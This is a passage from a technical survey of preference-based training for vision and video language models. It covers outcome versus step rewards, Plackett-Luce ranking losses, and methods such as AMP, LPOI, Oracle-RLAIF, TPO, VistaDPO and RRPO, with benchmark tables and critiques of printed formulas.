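There is a theoretical argument too. People often assume that learning from outcomes must take far more data, because one number at the end has to account for every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions it doesn't. They suppose that each of $H$ steps has a hidden reward and that the learner sees only the total. The learner fits step rewards so that their sums match the totals in $n$ examples. For any policy $\pi$, meaning any way of choosing steps, the error in its estimated total reward is then at most about

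$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions considered and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The important term is $C(\pi)$, the largest factor by which $\pi$ makes any one choice in any one situation more often than it occurs in the data. Earlier analyses used the same ratio for whole sequences, and that ratio can grow exponentially with sequence length. If a policy makes each of ten independent choices twice as often as they occur in the data, the ratio is 2 for each choice and 1,024 for the sequence.

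The proof works because different sequences pass through the same situations. Suppose the learner overrates an early step and underrates a later one, so that the errors cancel in one example. Other examples reach the same midpoint by another route, and their errors don't cancel. With enough examples, the totals determine the ratings of what comes before and after each situation. However, the guarantee requires a number of examples that grows with the cube of the number of steps.

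Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the exponential advantage disappears for language models. The situation a language model faces is the entire text so far, so two different solutions never reach the same situation, and the ratio for single choices essentially becomes the ratio for whole sequences. The theorem shows that outcome supervision isn't harder in principle, but not that this holds for a model writing out its reasoning.

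Jia and colleagues also prove in the same paper that a policy that maximises each step's advantage, the change in the success rate, maximises the outcome too. Rewarding the raw success rate, by contrast, can favour a worse policy. ProcessThinker averages raw success rates, so it can favour a model that gives the answer first.

But switching to advantages wouldn't help if the method still combined them into one number. In the worked example, the changes of +0.13, −0.56, +0.75 and +0.06 add up to 0.38, which, allowing for rounding, is the final success rate of 1 minus the starting rate of 0.63. Every correct response to that question would get the same total, whatever its steps, so GRPO would treat the total like an outcome reward. Advantages add information only if each one is applied to its own step. The VisualPRM experiments also found that they are the noisier quantity to estimate.

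Jia and colleagues' theory measures success by total reward, and the benchmarks for the 2026 training methods similarly mostly score final answers. A model that wrongly counts four cups but correctly says there are enough for a guest passes those tests. VisualProcessBench has human labels for individual steps, but researchers use it to test graders on other models' solutions. To find out whether step rewards make a model misread fewer pictures, someone would have to train it with and without them and have people mark the steps each version writes.

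## The case for ranking several responses

Labellers who rank compare several whole responses rather than looking more closely at the spans or steps in one. Ranking four descriptions of the kitchen gives six pairwise comparisons, because the best description is placed above three others, the second above two and the third above one.

A ranking can also include responses that are almost correct. Suppose one description is correct, a second puts the kettle on the wrong side of the woman, a third makes that mistake and invents the cat, and a fourth describes a restaurant with three chefs. If training uses only the first and the last, the model mainly learns not to describe a completely different scene, which it may rarely do anyway. The first and second differ only in the kettle's position. Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, object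 that pairwise training rejects a caption with one wrong detail in the same way as a completely unrelated caption.

Ranking is also simpler for labellers because they only have to compare responses to the same image. To give absolute scores from 1 to 5, they would have to decide what a 3 means and stick to it over thousands of images.

But a ranking doesn't record how far apart the responses are, or whether any of them is good. If all four descriptions mention a cat that isn't in the image, one of them still ranks first. A strict ranking also forces a choice where there may be no right one. Blume and colleagues give the example of two captions for an empty table, one that adds a bowl of fruit and another that adds a pitcher of water. Neither caption is clearly better, so any order between them is noise.

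### From an ordering to a loss

The usual model of rankings, Plackett-Luce, treats an ordering as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best of all $K$ responses, then the best of those left, and so on. At each stage, the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp r(x,y_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp r(x,y_j)}$$

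According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the early open models Starling 7B and 34B used a loss of this kind for ranked responses.

To train the model directly, replace each reward with its DPO form, $\beta d(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where $d(y)$ is again the log-ratio to the reference model. All the responses answer the same prompt, so the factor $Z(x)^\beta$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. The negative logarithm of what remains is the loss:

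$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, d(y_k)\big)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp\big(\beta\, d(y_j)\big)}$$

The last choice has only one candidate, so it contributes nothing. With two responses, the sum has a single term:

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\beta\, d(y_1))}{\exp(\beta\, d(y_1)) + \exp(\beta\, d(y_2))} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_1) - d(y_2)\,]\big)$$

This is the DPO loss, with $y_1$ as the preferred response and $y_2$ as the rejected one.

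### An ordering of four against six pairs

A ranking of four responses implies six pairwise comparisons but carries less information than six separate ones. Four responses have 24 possible orders, while six separate comparisons have 64 possible results, 40 of which contain a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The comparisons inside a ranking also depend on each other. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses the fact that, under the Plackett-Luce model, a ranking of $K$ responses yields only $K/2$ independent comparisons, rounded down, which is two for four responses.

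Pairwise judgements commonly form circles, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Automated Multi-level Preference for MLLMs* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), people and GPT-4V each compared three responses pair by pair. The judgements formed a circle about 14% of the time for people and 11% for GPT-4V, compared with 25% for coin flips. Asking for a ranking keeps circles out of the data, but it doesn't make the labeller more certain, and it hides conflicts that separate pairs would reveal.

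Developers can also split a ranking into its pairs and apply the DPO loss to each. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) analyses both options and notes that language-model developers were already splitting rankings. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which is about training robots from ranked behaviour, argues that splitting keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking.

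The difference is easy to see at the start of training, when every $d(y)$ is zero. Each loss then pushes the log-probability of each response up or down by a fixed amount, shown here in units of $\beta$:

| Response | Best against worst only | All six pairs | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +0.50 | +1.50 | +0.75 |
| Second | 0 | +0.50 | +0.42 |
| Third | 0 | −0.50 | −0.08 |
| Worst | −0.50 | −1.50 | −1.08 |

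The third response loses the first two choices and wins the last, so under Plackett-Luce its pushes are −1/4, −1/3 and +1/2, which nearly cancel. The pairwise loss over all six pairs clearly pushes it down. Both loss functions use all four responses, and their columns differ less from each other than either does from the first column. An experiment that compares a ranking with a single pair therefore can't separate any effect of using more responses from any effect of the listwise loss.

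### AMP: graded responses without a labeller

Zhang and colleagues' method, AMP, generates responses in one of two ways, both of which make their ranking predictable, so no one has to rank them.

The first method uses models of different sizes. LLaVA models with 2, 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters answer the same prompt, and their answers are ranked by model size on the assumption that larger models answer better. The dataset's own answer ranks highest, which gives up to five levels. The second method uses different amounts of training data. It trains one copy of a model on half of a dataset and another on all of it. This gives four levels, which from lowest to highest are the answers from the original model, the half-trained copy, the fully trained copy and the dataset. Using one family of models also keeps the writing style similar, although the top answer still comes from the dataset. *RLAIF-V*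 found that training was less effective when the preferred text came from a different source.

An automatic check then corrects the order. For each noun phrase in the dataset's answer, it looks for a close match in the generated answer, using the text half of CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared numerical space. It does the same for whole sentences and ranks the generated answers by the share matched. The check never uses the image, and it measures completeness but not invention, so a description that covers everything in the dataset's answer isn't ranked lower for adding an object that isn't in the image. Training on the corrected order still gave a lower hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, at 35%, compared with 49% for the uncorrected order and 44% when GPT-4V ranked the responses.

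The loss adds up ordinary DPO losses over every pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i<j} \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_i, y_j)$$

For pairs that include the best answer, Zhang and colleagues add a term that raises that answer's probability. Without this term, training sometimes lowered the probability of good and bad answers together, and the model began repeating itself. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios.

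They trained LLaVA 1.5 7B with two to five levels:

| Levels | Pairs per prompt | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | LLaVA-Bench: detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.69 | 47% | 74.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.88 | 42% | 84.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.17 | 35% | 89.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.96 | 41% | 84.8 |

Four levels did best, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that a fifth added noise to the ranking. The hallucination rates for four and five levels differ by about six of the 96 questions, so the difference could be chance. The gain from two levels to four is about twice as large and also appears on the other benchmark.

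Two further tests help to explain the gain. In the first, training on only the three pairs of neighbours from the four-level ranking gave a hallucination rate of 40%, while training on all six pairs gave 35%. The responses were the same, so the extra comparisons seem to have helped, although they also gave the model more to train on. In the second, Zhang and colleagues tested the value of near misses by training on a single pair, with the worst answer as the rejected one. Pairing it with the answer just above it gave a rate of 51%, and pairing it with the answer two places above gave 57%. The smaller gap in quality led to a lower rate even though the preferred answer was worse.

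AMP is therefore evidence for graded responses, but not for a listwise loss, because every term in its loss compares two responses.

### LPOI: ranking images for one answer

*LPOI* (Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim, 2025) uses the Plackett-Luce loss, but to rank images rather than answers. The answer stays fixed while an important object gradually disappears from the picture.

For the answer "a blue kettle stands to her left", an object detector finds the kettle and a program masks it by different amounts. In a list of five images, the mask covers 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the kettle's bounding box, and a red circle marks the masked area. A separate model, Idefics2-8B, checks whether the answer still fits the fully masked image. If it does, the program picks another object. Training then makes the answer most probable for the full image and less probable as more of the kettle is covered. The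 score of image $x_k$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the fixed answer given that image and the question $q$. These scores replace $\beta d(y_k)$ in the Plackett-Luce loss.

In the derivation above, $Z(x)$ cancelled because every response answered the same prompt. In LPOI, each image makes a different prompt with its own $Z(x_k, q)$, so the scores are no longer rewards up to a shared constant. The loss is still a sensible way to train the model to use the image. But LPOI involves no ranking of responses, so it can't show whether labellers should rank them.

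The full method adds this loss to ordinary DPO on a pair of answers, along with a term that keeps the preferred answer likely. On LLaVA 1.5 7B, it lowered the share of Object HalBench responses with an invented object from 49.7% to 24.3%. The share was 42.3% with DPO and 30.7% with mDPO, a pairwise method that contrasts the full image with a randomly cropped one. Coverage on AMBER rose slightly, from 49.8% to 51.9%, so the full method's improvement didn't come from naming fewer of the objects present.

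Longer lists take more compute to process, so Pesaran zadeh and colleagues also trained Idefics2-8B with each method for 20 hours on one graphics processor. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Object HalBench: an invented object | MMHal-Bench: hallucination rate | AMBER: any hallucination | AMBER: Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.3 | 43 | 7.6 | 36.5 |
| DPO | 6.0 | 51 | 6.8 | 36.4 |
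| mDPO | 8.7 | 42 | 6.5 | 37.2 |
| LPOI | 5.3 | 38 | 6.2 | 36.2 |

LPOI has the lowest error rates with the same resources, but the margins are small. It leads mDPO by about four questions on MMHal-Bench. The two methods also differ in more than list length, since LPOI masks the object the answer is about and mDPO crops at random.

Pesaran zadeh and colleagues tried lists of three, four and five images but not two, which would have shown what the intermediate images add. Going from three to five lowered the Object HalBench rate from 7.3% to 5.3% and left the MMHal-Bench rate at 36%. In a smaller experiment, the ranked images helped only when training also included the DPO loss on an ordinary pair of answers. Removing that loss raised the Object HalBench rate from 5.7% to 7.7%, which is worse than before training.

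### Caption chains: the same data with and without the order

Blume and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of ranking. They start with a detailed, accurate video caption and have Claude 3.7 Sonnet add one error at a time, keeping the earlier errors and roughly the same wording and length. Because each caption has one more error than the last, nobody has to judge their order.

They trained two small models on the same chains in three ways. DPO used only the top two captions. Multi-preference optimisation (MPO) used the whole chain but treated every caption below the first as equally bad. The third method used the Plackett-Luce loss on the full order. Claude then compared the captions that the trained models wrote with reference captions and scored them from 1 to 10 for relevance, which here means accurate statements without fabrication:

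| What training used | PerceptionLM-1B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Top two captions | 7.57 | 7.33 |
| Whole chain without its order | 7.57 | 7.35 |
| Whole chain in order | 7.67 | 7.46 |

The extra captions alone added almost nothing, and training on their order as well added about a tenth of a point. People preferred the ranking-trained PerceptionLM's captions to DPO's 56% of the time and to MPO's 53%, but with 100 videos per comparison, neither is clearly different from 50%. On two outside benchmarks, ranking did best for PerceptionLM. For Qwen, it was level with the other methods on one and barely ahead on the other.

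Ranking's small gain over DPO appeared only when Blume and colleagues also trained Qwen's vision encoder. With the encoder frozen, ranking scored 7.34 and DPO 7.33. The researchers argue that the language model can't distinguish such similar captions if the encoder doesn't capture the details that differ between them.

Longer chains generally gave better results here, whereas AMP did worse with five levels than with four. This is probably because each caption added to a chain has a known place in the order, while a fifth answer in AMP adds another chance to get the order wrong.

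### Scores, ranks and GRPO

Like listwise feedback, plain GRPO compares a group of responses to one prompt. But it needs the labeller or reward model to score each response, and the gaps between the scores affect training.

*GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, points out that GRPO reinforces a response only if it scores above the group's average. A reward model that ranks responses in the wrong order can therefore lead GRPO to reinforce worse responses, even if each score looks reasonable on its own.

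Someone who trusts the order more than the scores can keep only the order. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, do this for text models. Their argument is that developers usually train reward models on comparisons, so these models are better at telling which response wins than by how much. The best of $G$ responses gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced:

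$$\hat A_i = 2 - (\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the response's rank, starting from 1. With four responses, the advantages are +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2. These are the pushes from the six DPO pairs in the earlier table, multiplied by 4/3. So at the start of training, GRPO on the ranked group and DPO on the pairs from that ranking weight the responses in the same proportions.

Whether this helps depends on how reliable the scores are. Suppose four descriptions score 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.10. Plain GRPO gives the first three advantages of about 0.6 each and the last one −1.7. The rank-based version gives the third −0.67, although it is almost as good as the first. If the small gaps between the top three are noise, ranking amplifies it. Ties are a worse problem. The two kitchen descriptions with one invented object each both had an advantage of 0 under plain GRPO, but a strict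 ranking would raise the probability of one and lower that of the other.

Choi and colleagues found that their version reached the same reward as GRPO in fewer training steps. Part of that speed may come from larger updates. They calculate that the random part of the squared gradient is $4(G+1)/(3(G-1))$ times GRPO's, or about 1.7 at their group size of $G = 8$. A higher learning rate for plain GRPO might have reduced the difference in speed.

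### Oracle-RLAIF: ranking five responses about a video

*Oracle-RLAIF* (Shi, Glatt and colleagues, 2025) uses ranking to train a video model with 7 billion parameters. The model writes five responses to a prompt about a video, GPT-4o ranks them, and a modified GRPO turns the ranks into advantages. The method needs no reward model or value model. The ranker, which the paper calls an oracle, is an ordinary model and can be wrong.

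The main test is accuracy on Video-MME's multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.5% |
| VLM-RLAIF | 36.9% |
| DPO with the same ranker | 41.4% |
| Oracle-RLAIF | 43.2% |

VLM-RLAIF, which trains a reward model on AI preferences about videos, is a weak baseline here because it scores below the starting model. The important comparison is with DPO, which gained 3.9 points over the starting model, while Oracle-RLAIF gained 5.7. Training on pairs of responses was therefore enough to get most of the improvement.

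The remaining 1.8 points can't be attributed to ranking alone either, because DPO trained on two responses per prompt while the ranking method used five, and the training algorithms also differed. A fairer test would train DPO on all ten pairs from the same five responses. The gap could also be due to chance. Even over all 2,700 Video-MME questions, a score near 43% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 points, although testing both models on the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

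Results were also weaker when an open model replaced GPT-4o as the ranker. Shi and colleagues varied the number of responses from three to ten, and accuracy declined at ten. Ranking ten responses implies 45 pairwise comparisons, and a model ordering that many similar answers about a video probably gets more of them wrong. This fits the results from AMP and the caption chains, where longer lists helped only as long as the order was reliable.

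The first version of the paper, from October 2025, used a ranker that the team had trained for the task, and compared the resulting model with VLM-RLAIF's published model by type of question. The new model was more accurate on temporal perception (71.0%, against 49.8% for VLM-RLAIF) and action recognition (39.0% against 27.3%). It was less accurate on spatial reasoning (51.2% against 55.0%), spatial perception (32.5% against 35.1%) and summarising information (48.5% against 49.4%). Shi and colleagues suggest that ranking works less well for abstract or ambiguous questions, such as which holiday a video was probably filmed on, but they didn't test that explanation.

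#### The advantage formula

The modified GRPO compares GPT-4o's ranking with the model's own, obtained by sorting the responses by total log-probability. Each extra token lowers that total, so short responses tend to come high in the model's ranking whatever their quality.

Write $r_i$ for GPT-4o's place for response $i$ and $\hat r_i$ for the model's, both counted from 0. The formula discounts lower places, computes a penalty $\delta_i$ for each response, and subtracts it from the group's average penalty:

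$$D(r) = \frac{1}{(1+r)\,\log_2(2+r)}, \qquad \delta_i = 1 - \frac{D(\hat r_i)}{D(r_i)}, \qquad \hat A_i = \text{mean}_j(\delta_j) - \delta_i$$

The aim is to penalise disagreement between the two orders, especially about the top places. But in GRPO a positive advantage raises the probability of a response, so a good response that the model underrates needs a positive advantage. For example, a model might rank three responses in exactly the wrong order. The discounts for places 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0.32 and 0.17.

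| Response | GPT-4o's place | Model's place | Penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 2 | 0.83 | −2.2 |
| One error | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Two errors | 2 | 0 | −5.0 | +3.6 |

The best response gets the lowest advantage and the worst gets the highest, so maximising the objective would make the model's mistake worse. If the two orders agree, every advantage is zero and the ranking provides no training signal, whereas plain GRPO would still reinforce the best response.

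The paper's own examples have the same problem. In its appendix, the model can rank the best answer anywhere from first to fifth. The answer gets an advantage of +0.2887 if ranked first and −0.1943 if ranked last. So the more the model underrates the best answer, the less training encourages it.

These examples don't follow from the printed discount formula either. For place 1 the formula gives 0.3155, but the paper prints 0.7925. The printed values for places 1 to 4 match $\log_2(2+r)/(1+r)$, which multiplies by the logarithm where the formula divides by it. With those values, the three advantages in the table become −0.39, −0.06 and +0.44, and their signs stay the same. For another example, in which the model puts the fifth-place response fourth, the paper prints a ratio of 0.9757, which matches neither version. Both versions would give a ratio above 1 and a negative penalty, although the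 paper states that penalties always lie between 0 and 1.

A reversed sign in the code might explain why training worked anyway. The text describes maximising the objective, while the algorithm listing describes minimising it. Minimising would flip all three advantages, so the correct response would become more likely and the one with two errors less likely, as intended. But it would also turn the penalty for drifting from the earlier model into a reward. The accuracy figures may well be sound, but the formula as printed can't explain them.

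## Feedback on video: errors located in time

*Oracle-RLAIF* ranks answers about videos, but its method would work just as well on photographs. Answers about video can also be wrong about when events happened, in what order and for how long. For example, in a three-minute clip of the kitchen, the woman fills the kettle, then slices bread for a minute, and near the end a cat crosses the floor behind her for three seconds. A model writes that she slices the bread before filling the kettle, and that there are no animals in the room.

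The first statement names only real objects and actions, but puts the actions in the wrong order. The second is false because the cat appears for three of the video's 180 seconds. A labeller who sees ten evenly spaced frames gets one every 18 seconds, so the chance that any of them shows the cat is about one in six. Many labellers see only such frames, or a caption that a model wrote from them, because processing a whole video takes far more computation.

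### Wrong words and the moments that prove them wrong

When giving span-level feedback on a description of a photograph, a labeller marks which words are wrong. For a video, the labeller can also mark the seconds that show the error, but some errors are easy to locate only in the words or only in time. In the statement about animals, the wrong words are "no animals" and the evidence is the three seconds with the cat. If the model had invented a dog instead, the labeller could still mark the word "dog", but not a particular moment, because the evidence is that no dog appears anywhere in the clip. With the kettle and the bread, the evidence lies in two separate moments, but it isn't obvious whether to mark "then", both actions or the whole sentence.

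*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* makes a similar separation for images. It trains a preference based on the visual evidence, then adds terms for the answer's key span and for each token. The paper argues that the evidence preference alone is too coarse to control the wording. The video methods mostly use only one of the two kinds of location.

### Judging answers from captions

The early video projects used neither. In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4V write detailed captions for 900,000 videos, using ten frames from each. Their model then wrote six answers to each of 20,000 questions. ChatGPT, which never saw the videos, scored each answer from 1 to 5 after reading the question, a reference answer and the caption. The scoring cost less than $20. The team then paired answers that scored 3 or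 more with answers that scored below 3, producing about 17,000 pairs for ordinary DPO.

The resulting model, LLaVA-Hound-DPO, averaged 70.8% on three sets of short video questions, up from 62.7% before DPO. ChatGPT graded those answers too, so some of the gain may reflect ChatGPT's biases as a grader.

To check the labels, Zhang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's scores with scores GPT-4V gave directly from the frames. Across 490 videos, the two agreed on the better answer more than 70% of the time, excluding ties, and their scores correlated at 0.47. But GPT-4V had also written the captions, so this check could easily miss errors that come from the frames or from GPT-4V's reading of them. If the caption leaves out the cat, ChatGPT scores an answer that correctly mentions it as a hallucination, and DPO then makes that answer less likely.

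Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Videos using Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, used their own fine-tuned model as a judge and gave it both the video and a written narrative of it. To produce the narrative, the model described the video in clips of up to 20 frames, and the team joined the descriptions. The model then chose between two answers to each question. The team trained a reward model on 40,000 of these choices and used it to train the final model, VLM-RLAIF, with PPO. VLM-RLAIF gained 9 to 13 percentage points on three sets of video questions.

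They also varied what the judge could read, and scored the trained models on open-ended answers, on a five-point scale:

| What the judge used | Correctness | Understanding of time |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 2.79 | 2.28 |
| Video only | 3.26 | 2.78 |
| Video and one description | 3.44 | 2.97 |
| Video and descriptions of three clips | 3.63 | 3.23 |

The narrative accounted for nearly half of the gain in understanding of time, and dividing the video into clips also helped. So finer attention to the video can improve labels even when each label is just a choice between whole answers. But the judge may trust the narrative too much. In the paper's example, the narrative describes all of a weightlifter's lifts as successful, so the judge rejects an answer that says he fails the last one. If the narrative had been wrong, the label would have been wrong too. *Oracle-RLAIF* objects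 to the cost of training a reward model with narratives.

### Pairs made by hiding the evidence

A team can make one answer worse by controlling what the model sees, instead of asking a judge which answer is better. In *Temporal Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose a segment of a video, caption its frames with an image model, and have GPT-4o-mini write a question from the captions. The video model then produces the preferred response from the segment, and the rejected response from frames outside the segment or from only some of the frames inside it.

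In the kitchen clip, the question might be what crosses the floor. The preferred answer comes from the seconds with the cat and the rejected answer from the rest of the clip. GPT-4o-mini then reads the captions and discards pairs in which the preferred answer is wrong or the rejected one is better. The loss adds a term that keeps the preferred answer $r^+$ likely given the video $V$ and question $q$:

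$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(r^+ \mid V, q)$$

The method, TPO, uses the location of the evidence to create each pair, but the loss doesn't include that location. Li and colleagues compared TPO with several alternatives on LongVA-7B, using 10,000 pairs. LongVideoBench and MLVU test understanding of long videos.

| Training | LongVideoBench | MLVU | Video-MME |
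|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 58.8 | 52.6 |
| Supervised training on the preferred answers | 52.7 | 58.9 | 53.9 |
| LLaVA-Hound's method on the same videos | 52.6 | 59.3 | 53.7 |
| TPO without the filter | 52.5 | 60.1 | 53.6 |
| TPO | 54.2 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

On the same training videos, learning from pairs scored from captions did no better overall than imitating the preferred answers. Hiding evidence to produce the rejected answers worked better, but more than half of TPO's gain depended on its filter, which also uses captions. Results were best with equal numbers of rejected answers from missing evidence and from incomplete evidence. Using only one kind lowered scores by about three points on MLVU and about one point on the other two tests.

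The original LongVA did worse on MLVU with 128 frames than with 64, while the trained version kept improving as it received more frames. This also suggests that the model learned to find the relevant moment.

#### Asking for a particular kind of mistake

In *VideoPASTA*, Kulkarni and Fazli (2025) also choose the type of error. The model first answers each question from densely sampled frames. It then writes wrong answers from one frame per second, with instructions to make a mistake about space, time, or continuity between distant frames, such as taking a reappearing car for a new one. A text-only model checks that the wrong answers contradict the right ones. The team kept 7,020 of 90,000 candidate pairs.

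They apply DPO to whole responses and weight the average loss for each type of error:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spatial}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{temporal}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-frame}}$$

The loss as printed omits the reference model. On seven benchmarks, the method added 3.6 to 4.1 points to InternVL2.5 and 0.5 to 1.9 points to Qwen2.5-VL. Training on LLaVA-Hound's pairs, which had helped an earlier model, lowered InternVL2.5's score on MVBench, a general video test, by 5.6 points.

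The ablation by type of error used Qwen2.5-VL and four categories of question from Video-MME:

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Temporal | Spatial | Action | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.0 | 63.6 | 54.0 | 55.9 |
| Temporal errors | 2,300 | 44.0 | 67.1 | 49.2 | 51.3 |
| Spatial errors | 2,300 | 40.1 | 74.8 | 55.0 | 55.4 |
| Cross-frame errors | 2,300 | 43.3 | 66.8 | 54.9 | 57.2 |
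| All three | 7,000 | 45.2 | 78.6 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| TPO's pairs | 10,000 | 47.5 | 65.1 | 54.3 | 54.8 |

Training on temporal errors alone improved answers about time but made answers about actions and objects worse. Training on the mixture avoided this, but the mixture had three times as many pairs, so the benefit may come partly from the extra data. The effects of the error types also overlap, since training on spatial pairs raised the temporal score by five points.

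The questions, which a 38-billion-parameter model wrote in the main experiment, mattered a great deal. When InternVL2.5-8B wrote its own questions and answers instead, its gain on Video-MME fell from 4.1 points to 0.6. A pair can teach the model about the order of events only if its question is about that order.

### Preferences between clips

*VistaDPO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds the location of the evidence into the loss. From 3,878 videos, annotators produced about 7,200 questions, each with right and wrong answers, timestamps, key frames and boxes around the relevant objects. About 44% of the data concerns time and the rest concerns perception.

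The clip-level term compares video segments rather than answers. Let $c_w$ be the segment that the question is about and $c_l$ a segment of the same video that is irrelevant to it. With $d(y_w \mid c)$ as the log-ratio of the right answer given clip $c$, the term is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clip}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w \mid c_w) - d(y_w \mid c_l)\,]\big)$$

Training should make the answer "a cat" more likely when the input shows the cat than when it shows only the bread. As with LPOI's masked images, the two sides of the comparison have different prompts, so the normalising terms don't cancel. The paper lists only the right answer as an input to this term, but its printed formula uses the wrong answer in the second half.

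The full loss has five parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{response}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clip}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{object}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}$$

The response-level part is close to ordinary DPO but uses two wrong answers, one about the right scene and one unrelated to it. The video-level part contrasts the right video with an unrelated one, and the object-level part contrasts a key frame with a copy that masks the important object. The token-level part compares, token by token, how far the model has drifted from the reference model on the right and wrong answers, without using labels showing which words are wrong.

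Huang and colleagues added these parts to Video-LLaVA and tested it on VideoHallucer, which pairs ordinary questions with questions about things that aren't in the video. The overall score counts a pair only if both answers are right.

| What the loss includes | Overall score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 17.8 |
| Ordinary DPO on the same data | 38.1 |
| Response level, with two wrong answers | 39.8 |
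| Response and video levels | 46.6 |
| Response, video and clip levels | 49.4 |
| All five levels | 54.3 |

Ordinary DPO on carefully made pairs produced more than half of the total gain. The next largest addition, 6.8 points, came with the contrast between whole videos, which doesn't locate errors within a video. The clip level added 2.8 points at that stage, and removing it from the finished method lowered performance by only 1.3 points. Timestamps therefore helped, but less than the data or the coarse visual contrast.

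With LLaVA-Hound's pairs, the same model scored 29.5. The pairs raised accuracy on questions about absent things from 20.3% to 43.0% but lowered it on ordinary questions from 95.1% to 83.4%, which suggests that the model had partly just learned to answer "no". The full VistaDPO method raised accuracy on both kinds of question.

To test directly how models handle time, Huang and colleagues played VideoHallucer's temporal videos backwards and changed the correct answers to match. Video-LLaVA and the version trained on LLaVA-Hound's pairs did much worse, while the VistaDPO version did only slightly worse. The paper also reports that reversed videos make better rejected examples than random ones, with scores of 67.2 and 54.3. Those figures equal the main method's scores on two different benchmarks, so they may not be comparable.

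### Rewarding only the words that differ

Sarkar and Etemad (2025), in *Self-alignment of Large Video Language Models with Refined Regularized Preference Optimization*, locate the error in the text instead. They hide 25% to 50% of each frame, shuffle the frames, and ask the model a question whose right answer they already have. If the model gets it wrong, they use its answer as the rejected one. GPT-4o-mini then identifies the concepts that differ between the two answers and, for long answers, rewrites the right answer with the wrong concepts in it. The two texts therefore match except where they describe the video differently.

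Their method, RRPO, adds up the log-ratios only over the $N$ matched stretches of words that differ:

$$u = \beta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\,d(y_i^+) - d(y_i^-)\,\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RRPO}} = -\log\sigma(u) + \alpha \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y^+_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^+_{<t})\big)$$

If the right answer has "fills the kettle first" and the wrong one has "slices the bread first", the reward applies to the two actions but not to "first". The second term compares the model's predictions with the reference model's at every token of the right answer. Without it, a model could raise $u$ by producing the key words without a proper sentence around them. The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, which would reward drift from the reference model, but its explanation and results fit the sign used here.

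Sarkar and Etemad argue that RRPO makes gentler updates than DPO, because the upper bound on the size of DPO's gradient grows with the length of both responses, while RRPO's grows only with the number of differing words. For closely matched pairs, the contrast is smaller than the bounds suggest, since identical opening words cancel in DPO. RRPO still drifted much less from the starting model, ending with a divergence of about 1 compared with about 20 for DPO, even though it used a higher learning rate.

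The ablation on LongVU, a 7-billion-parameter model, separates the effects of the two ideas. TVBench tests understanding of time. The last column shows the average change across four benchmarks.

| Training | TVBench | VideoHallucer | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 39.2 | 0 |
| DPO | 54.3 | 40.9 | +0.7 |
| DDPO, the weighted loss from *RLHF-V* | 54.2 | 41.7 | +0.9 |
| RRPO without the drift penalty | 54.9 | 39.1 | +0.6 |
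| RRPO without the span reward | 54.3 | 43.0 | +1.7 |
| RRPO | 56.5 | 44.0 | +2.5 |

The span reward alone did no better than DPO. The drift penalty accounted for most of the improvement, and adding the span reward to it raised the average score by another 0.8 points. Most of that gain came from TVBench, which rose by 2.2 points, while scores on Video-MME and the long-video test barely changed. This is limited evidence that pointing to the wrong words helps most when the question is about time.

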